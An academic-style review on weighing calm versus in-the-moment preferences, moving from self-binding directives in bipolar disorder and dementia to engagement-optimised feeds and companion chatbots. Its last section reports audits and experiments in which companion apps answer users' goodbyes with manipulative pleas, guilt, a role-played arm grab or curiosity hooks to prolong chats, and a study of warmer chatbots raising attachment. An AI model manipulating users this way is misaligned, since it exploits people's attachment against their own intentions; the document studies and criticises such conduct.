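Gergel, Das and colleagues (2021) surveyed the mailing list of the charity Bipolar UK for *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder*. They asked whether it was a good idea to have a statement that a person's care plan should be respected even if the person no longer agrees with it during an episode of illness. Of the 932 people with bipolar disorder who completed the survey, 77% said definitely or probably yes, 13% were neutral and 10% said no.

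The researchers then analysed 565 usable written explanations. Of the people who wrote them, 82% endorsed the idea. This share is higher than the 77% mainly because neutral people seldom gave a usable explanation. Of the 463 endorsers, 411 (89%) wrote that their thinking becomes distorted when they are unwell. Only 13% mentioned practical benefits such as faster treatment or lower risk.

Nearly all of the 37 ambivalent people had practical worries, for example that a directive might go out of date or that nobody could be sure the person was of sound mind when writing it. Of the 65 who rejected the idea, half had similar worries, two-fifths thought that their thinking when unwell could still be valid, and two-fifths objected on grounds such as human rights or self-respect. One said that mania made them happy and productive, and that they did far more damage when depressed. Another feared giving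 power to a controlling family.

The researchers didn't record what state people were in when they answered, so the survey can't show that these verdicts would stay the same during an episode. If most respondents were well, the survey collected calm judgments about both states and missed the judgments people make while ill. Having lived through past episodes may not be enough to make calm judgments accurate, since smokers who knew craving well still underestimated it when calm. Jessica's case adds one verdict given during mania, which was the opposite of the survey verdicts.

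We still have good reason to trust the endorsers more than Ruth at breakfast, because some of what they describe involves false beliefs, not just different priorities. When manic, P has believed that the hospital was monitoring him through a device in his head. A judge can discard a refusal that rests on such a belief without deciding that calm people know best. But this reason doesn't apply to every refusal, since a person who simply enjoys being manic has made no comparable mistake.

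The response rate, counting carers, was only 5.6%, and respondents were mostly white British, female and well educated. People interested in advance planning were probably more likely to reply. Respondents also read, at the start of the question, that some people think such a statement is a good idea, and the question didn't mention physical force or detention. The results are good evidence that many people with bipolar disorder want to be able to bind themselves, but the 82% isn't a reliable estimate of the share of all patients who do.

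### When the person still has capacity

Decision-making capacity is the ability to make a particular decision, and doctors can normally override a patient's refusal of physical treatment only if she lacks it. A manic person may reason fluently and still lack capacity because she can't apply to herself facts she understands in the abstract. Gergel and Owen cite a study in which 97% of people admitted to a psychiatric ward with mania had impaired capacity to decide about treatment. But those patients were already ill enough to be in hospital, and a directive is most useful earlier, when many more people may still have capacity.

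*Against Ulysses contracts for patients with borderline personality disorder* (2020) notes that supporters of such contracts usually intend them to apply when the patient is most likely legally competent. The philosopher John Davis offers one defence of overriding competent refusals, based on how long each set of wishes lasts.

1. A person's values over time have more authority than a brief departure from them.
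2. The wishes that P has when he isn't manic persist through most of his life.
3. So doctors may follow those wishes even if P can still competently refuse.

The first premise is the problem. A religious convert also departs from what she has valued for most of her life, but doctors couldn't hold her to her old beliefs while she was competent. Having held a value for a long time is evidence that a person cares about it, but it doesn't show that she has lost the right to change her mind.

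Gergel and Owen propose that the signs should trigger an assessment instead of treatment. If P begins to show them, his team offers him the agreed treatment. If he refuses, they assess his capacity at once, using his own description of how he changes. They treat him against his will only if he lacks capacity, and if he has it, he may revoke the directive immediately. In *Self-binding directives in psychiatric practice*, Stephenson, Gieselmann and colleagues (2023) clarify the concept of this kind of capacity-sensitive directive and call for pilot projects with safeguards such as independent review.

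This protects a competent patient, but it doesn't give P the detention he asks for "even if I seem to still have some control". If he passes the assessment on Monday and loses his savings on Thursday, the directive has failed in its main purpose. The proposal reduces this problem by requiring assessors to consider P's history, so that they don't mistake an articulate conversation for good judgment. The problem can't be removed entirely, because waiting for incapacity will sometimes mean acting too late, while acting sooner will sometimes override someone who is entitled to refuse.

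### The human rights objection

Stephenson, Gieselmann and colleagues reviewed 50 articles and found that the reasons given for directives included increased autonomy, and the reasons given against them included reduced autonomy. Supporters use autonomy to mean a person's ability to live by her own long-term plans, while critics use it to mean her freedom from interference now. A directive limits some of that freedom to protect the plans, so it can increase autonomy in the first sense while reducing it in the second.

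The UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities goes further and rejects all involuntary treatment. Gergel and colleagues summarise its argument roughly as follows.

1. Everyone has a right to equal recognition before the law, including the right to make legally effective decisions.
2. Assessments of mental capacity depend on social and political context, and using them to remove that right discriminates against disabled people.
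3. Therefore states should abolish involuntary treatment and the capacity assessments used to justify it.

The committee also holds that disabled people have a right to plan in advance. Gergel and colleagues reply that patients exercise that right when they write a directive, and that refusing to honour it denies some of them the kind of control they most want. Gergel and Owen add that a person can regard her manic self as a break in her identity without losing her standing as a legal person. She keeps all her rights while doctors carry out her earlier decision.

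These replies count against the claim that every override ignores the patient's will. They don't answer the objection that advance planning can't include permission to use force, just as a person can't sell herself into slavery. A survey can't settle that objection either, because most patients' willingness to waive a protection doesn't mean the rest should lose it. One respondent who rejected directives wrote that even when mad they were still human and had the right to make bad decisions. The objection is strongest against directives that hospitals require or encourage as a condition of care, and weakest against those that patients ask for, draft with independent help and renew.

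### The thank-you test

Another way to justify an override is to ask the patient afterwards. Stephenson, Scholten and colleagues trace the "thank-you" theory to a 1975 work by Stone and Stromberg. It justifies coercion if a person needed treatment and lost capacity, then approves of the coercion after regaining it.

Many patients, but far from all, later approve of having been admitted or treated against their will. *Patients' views of involuntary hospital admission after 1 and 3 months* (Priebe and colleagues, 2010) followed 2,326 involuntary patients in eleven European countries. The share of those interviewed who thought their admission had been right ranged by country from 39% to 71% after one month and from 46% to 86% after three months. About three in ten of the original patients had dropped out by then. An earlier English study by Priebe and colleagues found that, a year after admission,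 40% thought it had been justified. In a smaller study of patients who had regained capacity, Owen and colleagues (2009) found that 83% approved of the decisions made for them. That figure may be higher partly because the study counted only people who had recovered.

The test is hard to use in practice because doctors must act before they know whether the patient will thank them. If 60% of patients will later approve, detaining everyone means acting against the settled wishes of the other 40%. Patients may also be reluctant to criticise people who could detain them again. And the test is one-sided unless someone also asks the patients whom doctors did not detain, many of whom may be just as grateful to have been left alone.

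A treatment can also produce the approval that is supposed to justify it, as Alice's AI assistant did. A drug or a long stay in hospital might make someone more compliant without restoring her judgment. Her approval is more convincing if she can explain what she had misunderstood, if it lasts after treatment ends, and if she criticises parts of what happened. Jessica approved of her detention but had found the assessment frightening, and she asked that police attend in future only if necessary.

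Stephenson, Scholten and colleagues argue that directives supply the advance request that the thank-you theory lacked. This helps with the 40%, since a doctor no longer has to guess from averages which patients will approve. But the request and the thanks both come from the well self, so they aren't two independent judgments against the manic self's. Similarly, the women's preferences before and after labour weren't two independent judgments against anaesthesia.

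### When the earlier self does not return

A person with dementia will not recover and give a calm verdict on an earlier directive. The philosopher Ronald Dworkin discussed Margo, a real woman with Alzheimer's disease who seemed remarkably happy. She enjoyed her mystery novels although she lost track of the story, and she painted much the same picture every day. In *Life's Dominion* (1993), Dworkin asks what doctors should do if, years earlier, such a woman had signed a document refusing treatment for any other life-threatening illness she developed after dementia began.

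He argues that they should let her die.

1. People have experiential interests, in enjoying how life feels, and critical interests, in living the kind of life they think good.
2. Critical interests concern the shape of a whole life, and Margo can no longer form new opinions about that.
3. Her earlier decision is therefore the last competent statement of her critical interests.
4. Respect for her autonomy requires following it, even though she now enjoys her life.

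Dworkin calls the authority of such earlier decisions "precedent autonomy." Gergel and Owen cite his example of a Jehovah's Witness who refuses blood transfusions in advance and then pleads for one while deranged. Dworkin holds that doctors must follow the earlier refusal.

Rebecca Dresser, in *Dworkin on Dementia* (1995), rejects the third and fourth steps. A healthy woman may know very little about what life with dementia will be like, and she can't revise her decision after finding out. Many people take life a day at a time and have no firm view of how their whole life should go. The patient with dementia has an interest in her books and her painting, and following the document would sacrifice that interest to a plan she no longer understands or cares about. On some theories of identity, she isn't the person who signed it.

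Agnieszka Jaworska disputes the second step in *Respecting the Margins of Agency* (1999). She distinguishes valuing something from merely wanting it. A person values something if she thinks it would be a mistake to stop caring about it, and she doesn't need to survey her whole life to think so. A woman who has forgotten what she did this morning may still believe it matters to be kind to the other residents. If so, she can still have critical interests, and carers should help her act on them instead of treating her old document as the only evidence of what they are.

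Jaworska's argument protects people in the earlier stages of the disease, but it may not apply to someone who has lost even this ability, and for them the dispute between Dworkin and Dresser remains. Dresser has the better case where the patient is content and following the document would end her life, because the woman who signed it was calmly judging a state she had never been in. Dworkin's view is more persuasive where following the earlier wishes places little burden on the present patient, such as keeping a religious diet she no longer remembers choosing.

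### Conditions for deferring to the earlier verdict

If we suppose that Margo had signed the document, comparing her with Jessica helps identify what makes it defensible to enforce an earlier verdict.

| Condition | Jessica | Margo |
|---|---|---|
| She was capable and free of pressure when she wrote it | Yes, and a psychiatrist recorded her capacity | Possibly |
| She knew from experience the state she was planning for | Yes, from several episodes | No |
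| Others can show that illness has impaired her later judgment | Yes, partly from signs she described herself | Yes |
| Following it imposes a limited and temporary cost | Mostly: a frightening assessment and a stay in hospital | No: she dies |
| She is likely to regain the ability to judge and revise it | Yes | No |

Margo could meet the first and third conditions, so competence when writing and incompetence later aren't enough by themselves. Jessica's directive is easier to defend because she had learned what mania does to her, and because following it restored her power to revoke it.

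The conditions matter more as the force increases. Ruth's app could close at 23:20 on her instructions without a psychiatrist's report, since she would lose only an evening's conversation and could change the setting the next day. P, by contrast, wants doctors to detain him before anyone can show that he has lost his judgment. He knows mania from long experience and would recover his ability to revoke the directive. His request meets every other condition, but doctors would normally need evidence that he had lost his judgment before they could use force.

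## Judging feeds that optimise for engagement

P told his doctors in advance which of his verdicts to follow. People who open a video or social media feed rarely leave such instructions, so the company that runs it infers what they want from what they do. Suppose Ruth also uses a short-video app. When she opens it at 22:30, software predicts how long she would watch each available clip and how likely she is to like or share it, then shows her the clips with the highest predictions. It updates its predictions based on what she does. The company also runs A/B tests, which randomly give groups of users different versions of the app, and keeps the version that people use more. Selecting content by how much use it produces is called engagement optimisation.

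All these data come from the time Ruth spends watching. They don't include her plan to stop after fifteen minutes or her wish at 08:00 that she had gone to bed. They also don't reliably record her verdict in the moment, because she may keep watching while telling herself to stop.

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares a company that runs a feed to a party host who notices that a guest has eaten all the crisps and refills the bowl. The guest may love crisps, or may wish the host would put the bowl somewhere else. In their model the company cares only about its users' welfare, so the harm comes entirely from mistaking what people do for what they want. A company that earns money from advertising has a further reason to keep people watching.

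### Why more use can mean less welfare

Kleinberg and colleagues model the user as two decision-makers, an impulsive "system 1" and a reflective "system 2". Each clip appeals to system 1 with probability p, which they call the content's "moreishness". If the clip appeals to system 1, the user goes on to the next one without considering whether to leave. If it doesn't, system 2 decides whether to stay. System 2 also decides whether to open the app at all, and it correctly forecasts how the visit will go on average.

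System 2 gets an average value of v̄ from each clip for as long as it is interested, and after each clip its interest continues with probability q. Every clip also costs the user W, the value of what she could have done instead. If she opens the app, her expected welfare S and the expected number of clips T are:

S = (v̄ − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

T = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

While Ruth is interested, she gains v̄ − W from each clip, and her interest lasts for 1/(1 − q) clips on average. Then she has had enough, but she can't leave until a clip fails to grip her. That takes another p/(1 − p) clips on average, and she loses W on each of them. If S is negative, she doesn't open the app.

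Suppose v̄ is 3 and W is 1, in invented units.

| Content | p | q | Clips per visit | Ruth's welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The original feed | 0 | 0.8 | 5 | 10 |
| Clips that interest her for longer | 0 | 0.9 | 10 | 20 |
| More moreish clips | 0.83 | 0.8 | 10 | 5 |
| Very moreish clips | 0.9 | 0.8 | 14 | 1 |
| Even more moreish clips | 0.92 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |

Ruth's visits can double in length, from 5 clips to 10, either because her interest lasts longer or because the clips are more moreish. An A/B test of session length would give the same result for both changes, even though the first doubles her welfare and the second halves it. If the company keeps making the clips more moreish, her use rises until the visits are worth nothing to her, and then she deletes the app. The company would lose one of its heaviest users without warning.

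Moreishness isn't always bad, because gripping content may also be better. If raising p to 0.5 also raised v̄ to 3.4, Ruth would watch one unwanted clip per visit, but her welfare would rise from 10 to 11. A company can misread engagement even when nobody acts on impulse. Someone who needs to fix a tap might watch ten padded videos because no short one is available, and get less from all ten than she would have from one good short one.

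Kleinberg and colleagues assume that system 2's preferences are the person's actual preferences. This gives the calm verdict authority, so clips that Ruth watches on impulse count for nothing. Suppose that she would value each of those clips at 1.5 if asked while watching, and that a judge gives this verdict a weight of w. Each extra clip then adds 1.5w − 1 to her welfare, which is positive if w is more than two-thirds. At full weight (w = 1), the very moreish feed would score 10 + 9 × 0.5 = 14.5 instead of 1, and making it more moreish would increase her welfare further.

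Without the assumption, we therefore can't conclude that the extra clips harm Ruth. Session length still doesn't measure welfare, because she would behave the same way whether the judge gave those clips full weight or none. The company also can't count every extra clip as approved. In the model, system 1 keeps Ruth watching without her considering whether to leave, so she may not have formed a verdict until somebody asks.

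### What it takes to retrain a feed

Companies can reply that users train their own feeds, and that anyone who dislikes what she sees can skip it. Shirali (2025), in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, works out the burden this would place on her. In the model, her reflective system determines whether she opens a recommendation, and her impulsive system how long she then stays.

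Suppose one kind of content, A, holds Ruth for 10 items once she starts, while another kind, B, holds her for only 4 but is worth more to her. If she always opens both, the platform does better by offering A. If she still always opens B but opens A only a fraction f of the time, the platform can expect 10f items from offering A and 4 from offering B. It gains by switching to B only if 10f is less than 4, so Ruth has to skip A more than 60% of the time, and each time she skips it she loses whatever it would have been worth to her.

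Other users can make this harder. Suppose 30% of users always refuse A and the other 70% open everything. Offering A to someone the platform knows nothing about then produces 7 items on average, while B still produces 4. So the platform starts with A, and Ruth has to show that she is different by refusing it. If A is worth 8 to her and B is worth 10, refusing A once loses her 8 and gains her 2 on each later recommendation. She recovers the loss after four later recommendations, so refusing is worthwhile only if she looks further ahead than that. Otherwise, her best strategy is to keep opening A, and the platform will keep offering it.

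A button for showing disinterest would help, even if pressing it were slightly annoying. In Shirali's model, Ruth could press it and still open A almost 40% of the time. If pressing it made her lose 1, her total loss at the start would be about 4.8 + 1 = 5.8 instead of 8, and she would need to look only 3.9 recommendations ahead.

Shirali has not tested the model on users, and it assumes that they know what each kind of content is worth to them and that the algorithm is given their strategies. But the model gives a good reason not to treat continued use as consent. Ruth may prefer B at every moment and still open A, because the drawbacks of changing the feed come now and the benefits later. Changing it will be hardest for people who give the future little weight, who are also the people a judge has most reason to worry about.

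### Recommending for what people will actually watch

If clicks are misleading, a company could instead recommend whatever people say is most valuable. Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2024), in *Recommendation and Temptation*, explain why this can fail. One of them once ordered *Lawrence of Arabia* from a DVD-by-post service and returned it unwatched four months later, but eventually watched it on a fifteen-hour flight, when there was little else to do.

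In their model, every option has an enrichment value, which is what the user really wants from it, and a temptation value, which is its immediate appeal. Users choose the option with the highest weighted average of the two. They can also leave the platform and do something else. As an example with invented scores, suppose a student gives enrichment a weight of 25% and temptation 75%.

| Option | Enrichment | Temptation | Score when choosing |
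|---|---|---|---|
| Serious documentary | 10 | 2 | 4 |
| Popular science show | 6 | 7 | 6.75 |
| Cat videos | 1 | 9 | 7 |
| Gambling online, off the platform | 0 | 8 | 6 |
| Studying, off the platform | 9 | 3 | 4.5 |

If the student would otherwise gamble, the platform should recommend the popular science show, because she would turn down the documentary and the show is the most enriching option she will accept. If she would otherwise study, the show would keep her from her books. The platform should then recommend the documentary, because she'll turn it down and go back to work. Anwar and colleagues prove that, in their model, the best strategy is to choose each recommendation to maximise the person's expected enrichment.

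In simulations by Anwar and colleagues, this method produced more enrichment than recommending by clicks, by ratings, or by enrichment or temptation alone. They also tested it with film ratings from MovieLens, but the data didn't record what people had turned down, so they simulated the clicks and measured success in a world built from their own model's estimates. The result shows that the method works if people choose as the model assumes, but it doesn't show that people choose that way. They add that the method suits services like Netflix and YouTube better than social networks, where people have consumed a post almost as soon as they see it.

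The method assumes that ratings reflect enrichment more than choices do, because people think more when they rate something. This is another way to give more weight to a calmer verdict. It also raises the problem of authority, because a platform that shows a student something dull so that she'll go and study is managing her without telling her.

### What happened when people used less

The most detailed field evidence on overuse comes from *Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2021). For a 2020 experiment, the researchers recruited about 2,000 American adults through advertisements on Facebook and Instagram and had them install an app that recorded their screen time. The study covered Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers.

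Some participants could set daily time limits for each app. Changes took effect the next day, so in most cases a person who wanted to keep scrolling couldn't remove the limit right away. Nobody paid these participants to set limits, but 78% set ones that restricted their use and kept them into the final weeks. Access to the limits reduced use by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over twelve weeks. Participants would give up $4.20 on average to keep this access for three weeks.

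In a separate randomisation, the researchers offered some people $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use over three weeks. The payment reduced use by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. Because using the apps less had weakened the habit, people who had received the payments still used them 19 minutes a day less than the control group in the three weeks after the payments stopped, and 12 minutes less in the three weeks after that.

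Allcott and colleagues combined these results in an economic model. They treated the 22-minute effect of the limits as the direct effect of self-control problems, then added the effect of habit, since overuse today increases use tomorrow. They estimated that without self-control problems, people would use these apps 48 minutes a day less, a reduction of 31%.

Allcott and colleagues define a self-control problem as using an app more than one would have chosen in advance, so their 31% estimate relies on the calm verdict from before the event, much as the long-run criterion does. The experiment also didn't change anyone's feed, so it can't separate the effect of engagement optimisation from that of boredom or messages from friends. The estimate therefore doesn't show that the apps exploited people for 31% of the time they spent on them.

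The size of the estimate also depends on assumptions about how demand and habits work, and the participants weren't representative of American adults. The estimate rose when the researchers reweighted the sample to resemble the population more closely. But they also used surveys to guide participants through setting limits that matched their ideal use, and they suspect the limits would have had less effect without this guidance. They ran the study early in the pandemic, before short videos became so widespread.

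Individuals varied widely around the average of 48 minutes. *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026), a policy paper based on the same experiment, reports that about 42% of participants didn't want to change how much they used their phones, while about 40% wanted to cut their use by more than a fifth. In the model, self-control problems accounted for less than 10 minutes of use a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%.

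The benefits of using less were modest. The payments raised an overall measure of well-being by 0.09 standard deviations, mainly because people could concentrate better. The payments had no clear effect on happiness, life satisfaction, anxiety or depression. The policy paper also cites a 2025 experiment in which people who deactivated Facebook or Instagram for a further five weeks improved by only about 0.05 standard deviations on a similar measure. People can spend more time on an app than they would like and still get a lot from it.

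### Changing what the feed recommends

To find out whether the choice of content matters, researchers have to change the recommendations. *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* (Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues, 2023) reports a preregistered experiment that did this with 6,488 people. The recommendations were generated in real time from either a person's actual preferences or the preferences the person would ideally have. People clicked somewhat less on recommendations based on their ideal preferences, but felt more strongly that they were better off and had spent their time well.

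This is better evidence about feeds than the time-limit experiment, because people received different recommendations. It also shows that engagement and people's own assessment can move in opposite directions when a company changes what it optimises for. Milli and colleagues found something similar on Twitter. As Anwar and colleagues describe the study, users felt fewer negative emotions and were more satisfied when political tweets were chosen by their stated preferences than when they were chosen for engagement.

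But someone who has just seen content that matches their ideals may report that the time was well spent partly because they think it should have been. Neither result shows that people would keep using such a feed for months when they could easily switch to a more tempting one, which is the problem the unwatched DVD illustrates.

### Are people just reporting guilt?

A defender of engagement optimisation can argue that clicks are more honest than surveys.

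1. People learn that scrolling is a waste of time and that they ought to do less of it.
2. When a researcher asks, they repeat this norm or express guilt about breaking it.
3. Their behaviour shows what they enjoy when nobody is judging them.
4. Therefore a company should trust the behaviour.

The first two steps have some support. In the survey by Allcott and colleagues, social media and smartphone use were among the activities that people most often said they did too much or too little, along with exercise, saving for retirement and unhealthy eating. People hear a lot of advice about all of these. A participant who had just told a researcher her ideal screen time might also have set a limit to seem consistent.

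Allcott and colleagues reply that their participants kept their limits for weeks, whereas the gym members who accepted contradictory contracts had made a single choice about something unfamiliar. Participants who used the limits also tended to report more difficulty controlling their phone use. And when the researchers asked people to choose between the payment for cutting their use and a fixed sum, 24% said they valued the payment more highly because they wanted an incentive to use their phones less.

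These choices are good evidence that many people meant what they said, but weaker evidence of why, since a person can also spend $4.20 to relieve her guilt. As with Ruth's complaints about her evening, it helps to ask whether people are reporting a harm or only a standard they have picked up from others. The improvement in concentration suggests that complaints of harm can be accurate. If someone has thought about a standard and adopted it as her own, its having come from other people is no reason to ignore it.

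The third step of the argument is the weakest, because social pressure affects behaviour too. The 2026 policy paper cites work by Bursztyn and colleagues, who found that people can value a platform as long as others are on it and still be worse off than if it didn't exist. They stay because leaving would cut them off from the others. Their daily use is therefore no better a guide to what they want than their survey answers.

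### How to audit a feed

In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google negligent in the design of their platforms and awarded $6 million in damages. Allcott and colleagues note that such cases need a way to distinguish addictive features from merely engaging ones. They propose calling a feature addictive if people use it in the moment but would choose in advance not to have it. That rule again lets the calm verdict override the others, so an audit should collect the others before applying it.

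Suppose an auditor wants to know whether autoplay, which starts the next clip automatically, exploits the users of Ruth's video app.

1. **Compare two versions.** The auditor turns autoplay off for a random half of users for several weeks. People can then judge the effect of autoplay instead of their general opinion of the app.
2. **Sample people, not visits.** If 50 people open the app twice a week and another 50 open it 18 times, a survey that appears in random visits will reach a heavy user 90% of the time. The sample should also include people who have deleted the app, since they may have the strongest objections.
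3. **Ask at several moments.** The auditor asks how long people intend to stay when they open the app, whether they want to continue while they are watching, and whether they approve of the visit as they leave, the following afternoon and a month later. An afternoon is better than the next morning, when people may be tired. Each person answers at only one or two of these moments on any day. Some users should get no questions during a visit, because a question works like a break and may itself prompt people to leave.
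4. **Give everyone the same facts.** Before asking for a calm verdict, the auditor tells people how long they watched and whether autoplay was on. The question should concern the feature, such as "Would you have wanted the next clip to start by itself?", and the auditor should ask why.
5. **Check the answers against choices.** People can choose whether to keep autoplay, both while they are watching and when they are calm, with the change taking effect the next day. The auditor can also offer time limits that people may override after a short wait. Allcott and colleagues randomly varied this wait between nothing, two, five and twenty minutes. If people give up on overriding a limit during a two-minute wait, that suggests a brief temptation was keeping them there.
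6. **Compare satisfaction with session length.** In the model by Kleinberg and colleagues, satisfaction that falls in the longest visits is a sign of moreish content. The gap between intended and actual use is another. If people want 5 clips and watch 8, the extra 3 imply that p is 0.75. The company shouldn't simply try to eliminate this gap, because a feed that nobody opened would have no gap at all.

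The auditor should also check how many people open the app. If fewer people open it but stay longer, the feed may have become harder to stop using, and some users may have begun to avoid it.

The results need sorting by person before anyone averages them. If 60 users score autoplay at +2 and 40 score it at −2, the average is +0.4, and a company that looked only at the average would miss the 40 who object.

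| A user's verdicts on autoplay | What the auditor can conclude |
|---|---|
| Disapproves while watching and when calm | If autoplay kept her there through a weakness in her judgment, it exploited her |
| Approves while watching, disapproves when calm | The verdicts conflict, so the reasons and any mistaken beliefs matter |
| Disapproves while watching, approves when calm | Her calm approval may overlook how hard it was to stop, so she should judge again with her earlier answer in front of her |
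| Approves in both states, knowing how it affected her | Autoplay did not exploit her, however long she watched |

Heavy use alone is therefore no reason to overrule someone. A housebound man may watch for five hours a day, know exactly how autoplay affects him, turn down a time limit offered free of charge and still think a month later that the evenings were well spent. The auditor should check that he isn't merely resigned to his habit, for example by asking whether he would choose the same feed again after a week without it. A single audit may not reveal whether the feed helped produce his approval, but the auditor should accept his verdict unless there is evidence that it did.

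Neither his approval of autoplay nor other people's objection to it justifies making the choice for everyone. The company could leave autoplay off until a user chooses it, and ask again a few weeks later when the user isn't already watching. Allcott and colleagues suggest something similar for time limits: either regular prompts to consider setting a limit, or default limits that people can adjust or turn off. Most major platforms and devices already offer limits, but few people use them, partly because companies put them deep in the settings menus.

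## Judging companion chatbots

People have long felt close to television presenters who have never heard of them, but a chatbot can "talk back", as *How AI Companionship Develops* (Hwang, Li and colleagues, 2025) puts it. This changes how the endorsement test applies. When Ruth says goodnight to her companion app, she tells it that she has decided to leave, and the app can answer with an appeal composed for that moment. An autoplay feed receives no such message. The app may also create, over weeks of conversation, the longing that makes her state hot, whereas a baker who sells bread to hungry people didn't cause their hunger.

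*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (De Freitas, 2026) offers a theory of why leaving a companion chatbot can be hard. People seek comfort from those they are attached to, and they also feel moved to look after anyone who seems distressed. A companion that sounds hurt by a goodbye engages both motives, so a user who leaves gives up a source of comfort and feels that she is abandoning someone in need. If the theory is right, a companion's pleas to stay should work better on people who are more attached to it, but this is still only a prediction.

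### What happens when users say goodbye

De Freitas and colleagues found that users said goodbye in 23% of 2,650 conversations with Cleverbot, an early chatbot, and in about 12% of conversations with each of two newer companions. Farewells were more common in longer conversations, and more than half of users said goodbye in some of the longest. The most engaged users are therefore the most likely to tell the app they want to stop.

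Their audit of replies to farewells, 200 for each of six apps, found large differences between the apps.

| App | Manipulative replies |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59% |
| Talkie | 57% |
| Replika | 31% |
| Character.ai | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The 37% figure is the average for the first five apps. Including Flourish, a wellness app, lowers the average to 31%. About a fifth of the manipulative replies implied that leaving would hurt the chatbot, as the plea to Ruth did. Each farewell followed only four exchanges, so the audit shows how the apps treat new users but may not show how they treat someone who has talked to the same character for a year.

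To measure how manipulative replies to a goodbye affect how long people stay, the researchers had 1,161 American adults chat for fifteen minutes with a companion called Jessie. A pop-up then told them the required time was over and asked them to choose a farewell. Jessie replied with either a neutral goodbye or one of five manipulative messages taken from the audit. People could leave at once or keep chatting for up to ten more minutes.

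| Jessie's reply | Average time spent afterwards | Average messages sent afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| A neutral goodbye | 16 seconds | 0.2 |
| A hint that it had one more thing to say | 98 seconds | 3.6 |
| A role-played grab of the user's arm | 63 seconds | 1.6 |
| A complaint that the user hadn't answered | 55 seconds | 1.5 |
| A protest that the user was leaving already | 43 seconds | 1.0 |
| A plea that it existed only for the user | 42 seconds | 0.9 |

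The claim that these tactics raise engagement up to fourteen times refers to the number of messages people sent after the hint. The hint added less than a minute and a half to the conversation, and the plea most like the one Ruth received added 26 seconds. Ruth stayed for ninety minutes, and the experiment doesn't show that one message can keep anybody that long. The participants also had no history with Jessie and said goodbye because the researchers told them to, so they may have had little reason to hurry away.

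When the researchers repeated the test with 1,160 people, those who received the hint rated their curiosity at about 68 out of 100, compared with 51 for those who got a neutral goodbye. Both groups rated their expected enjoyment of continuing at around 57, so enjoyment doesn't explain why people stayed after the hint. The hint worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after fifteen. Guilt didn't explain the effect of any tactic, perhaps because fifteen minutes is too short for people to feel they owe a chatbot anything.

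The researchers also read 250 conversations from people who had sent at least one more message after a manipulative reply. In 75% of them, the person said again that they were leaving. About 43% replied politely, sometimes reassuring the chatbot, and 15% reacted with discomfort or pushed back. Most of these people were still trying to leave, so their verdict in the moment agreed with the decision they had already announced. Ruth is a harder case than most of these because at 23:30 she is glad that she stayed.

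Complaints are a poor guide to which tactics work. In a last experiment, 1,137 people read a short exchange and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app. The average was 74 out of 100 for the grabbed arm, 70 for the plea, 46 for a neutral goodbye and 43 for the hint, although the hint had held people longest. Readers recognised the hint as more manipulative than a neutral goodbye, but they didn't say they would be more likely to quit over it. They were calm, but they had little to reflect on, because the exchange ended before they could find out whether the chatbot had anything to say.

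### Four weeks with a warmer or colder chatbot

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a much longer experiment on whether a chatbot can create longing. The researchers recruited 2,028 British adults to match the census, and 1,996 of them had at least one conversation. Participants talked to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers randomly decided whether each person would discuss personal matters or British politics, and whether the chatbot would remember earlier conversations.

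They also randomly set how strongly the chatbot sought a relationship. To do this, they trained a steering vector, a fixed pattern of numbers that they could add to the language model's internal activity while it wrote. Adding the pattern made the model joke, express feelings, claim experiences of its own and show more interest in the user. Subtracting it made the model formal and distant. They used five settings, from −1 to +1, and most comparisons are between the two warm settings and the two cold ones. Users could have overridden written instructions more easily by asking the chatbot to behave differently.

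After the first conversation, people rated the warm chatbots 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the lead had shrunk to 4 points, because ratings fell by about 0.17 points per session for the warm chatbots and rose by 0.19 for the cold ones. People didn't find the warm chatbots more helpful at any stage.

Attachment, by contrast, increased. Every Friday, participants rated how sad they were that the week's conversations had finished, which the researchers call separation distress. It was 6 points higher on average with the warm chatbots. It also rose by about 2 points a week across all settings, and slightly faster with the warm ones, though most of the rise came in the last week of the month, when people were about to lose access. Participants' sense that the chatbot understood them declined over the same period. People who had used a warm chatbot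 ended the month 6 points more inclined to seek AI companionship.

The effects of warmth on attachment peaked at +0.5, and people liked the warmest chatbots less. The researchers estimated that the typical model released in 2025 would be at about +0.28 on the same scale.

Robinson and Berridge described a pattern in addiction in which people want something more while liking it less. Kirk and colleagues looked for this pattern by checking whether each person's separation distress and ratings of the chatbot rose or fell over the month.

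| | Separation distress rose | Separation distress fell |
|---|---|---|
| Liked the chatbot more | 45.2% | 13.8% |
| Liked the chatbot less | 23.0% | 18.1% |

The 23.0% includes people who used cold chatbots. To isolate the effect of warmth, the researchers calculated a number needed to harm, which was also 23, by coincidence. For every 23 people who got a warm chatbot instead of a cold one, one additional person came to want it more while liking it less. Together with the odds ratio that Kirk and colleagues report, this implies that about 25% of people with warm chatbots showed the pattern, against about 21% with cold ones. The number needed to harm was 11 for people who discussed personal matters with a warm chatbot, compared with those who discussed politics with a cold one.

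The researchers call this pattern "decoupled dependency", which may be too strong. The study fixed how often people talked to the chatbot, so nobody could overuse it, and "wanting" means being sadder when the week ended. People whose sadness rose slightly were grouped with those whose sadness rose steeply. The tests were one-sided, so they could detect only an increase in harm. The p-value for warmth was 0.025, which would be about 0.05 in an ordinary two-sided test, so the evidence for it is fairly thin. The evidence for the combination of warmth and personal conversation is stronger.

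The warm chatbots did not measurably improve psychosocial health. Participants answered standard questionnaires about depression, anxiety, loneliness, well-being and social contact before and after the month. The estimated effect of warmth on emotional health was zero, with a margin of 0.05 standard deviations either way. People felt slightly better right after talking to a warm chatbot than to a cold one, but that benefit shrank over the month. Those who discussed personal matters ended up in marginally worse emotional health than those who discussed politics.

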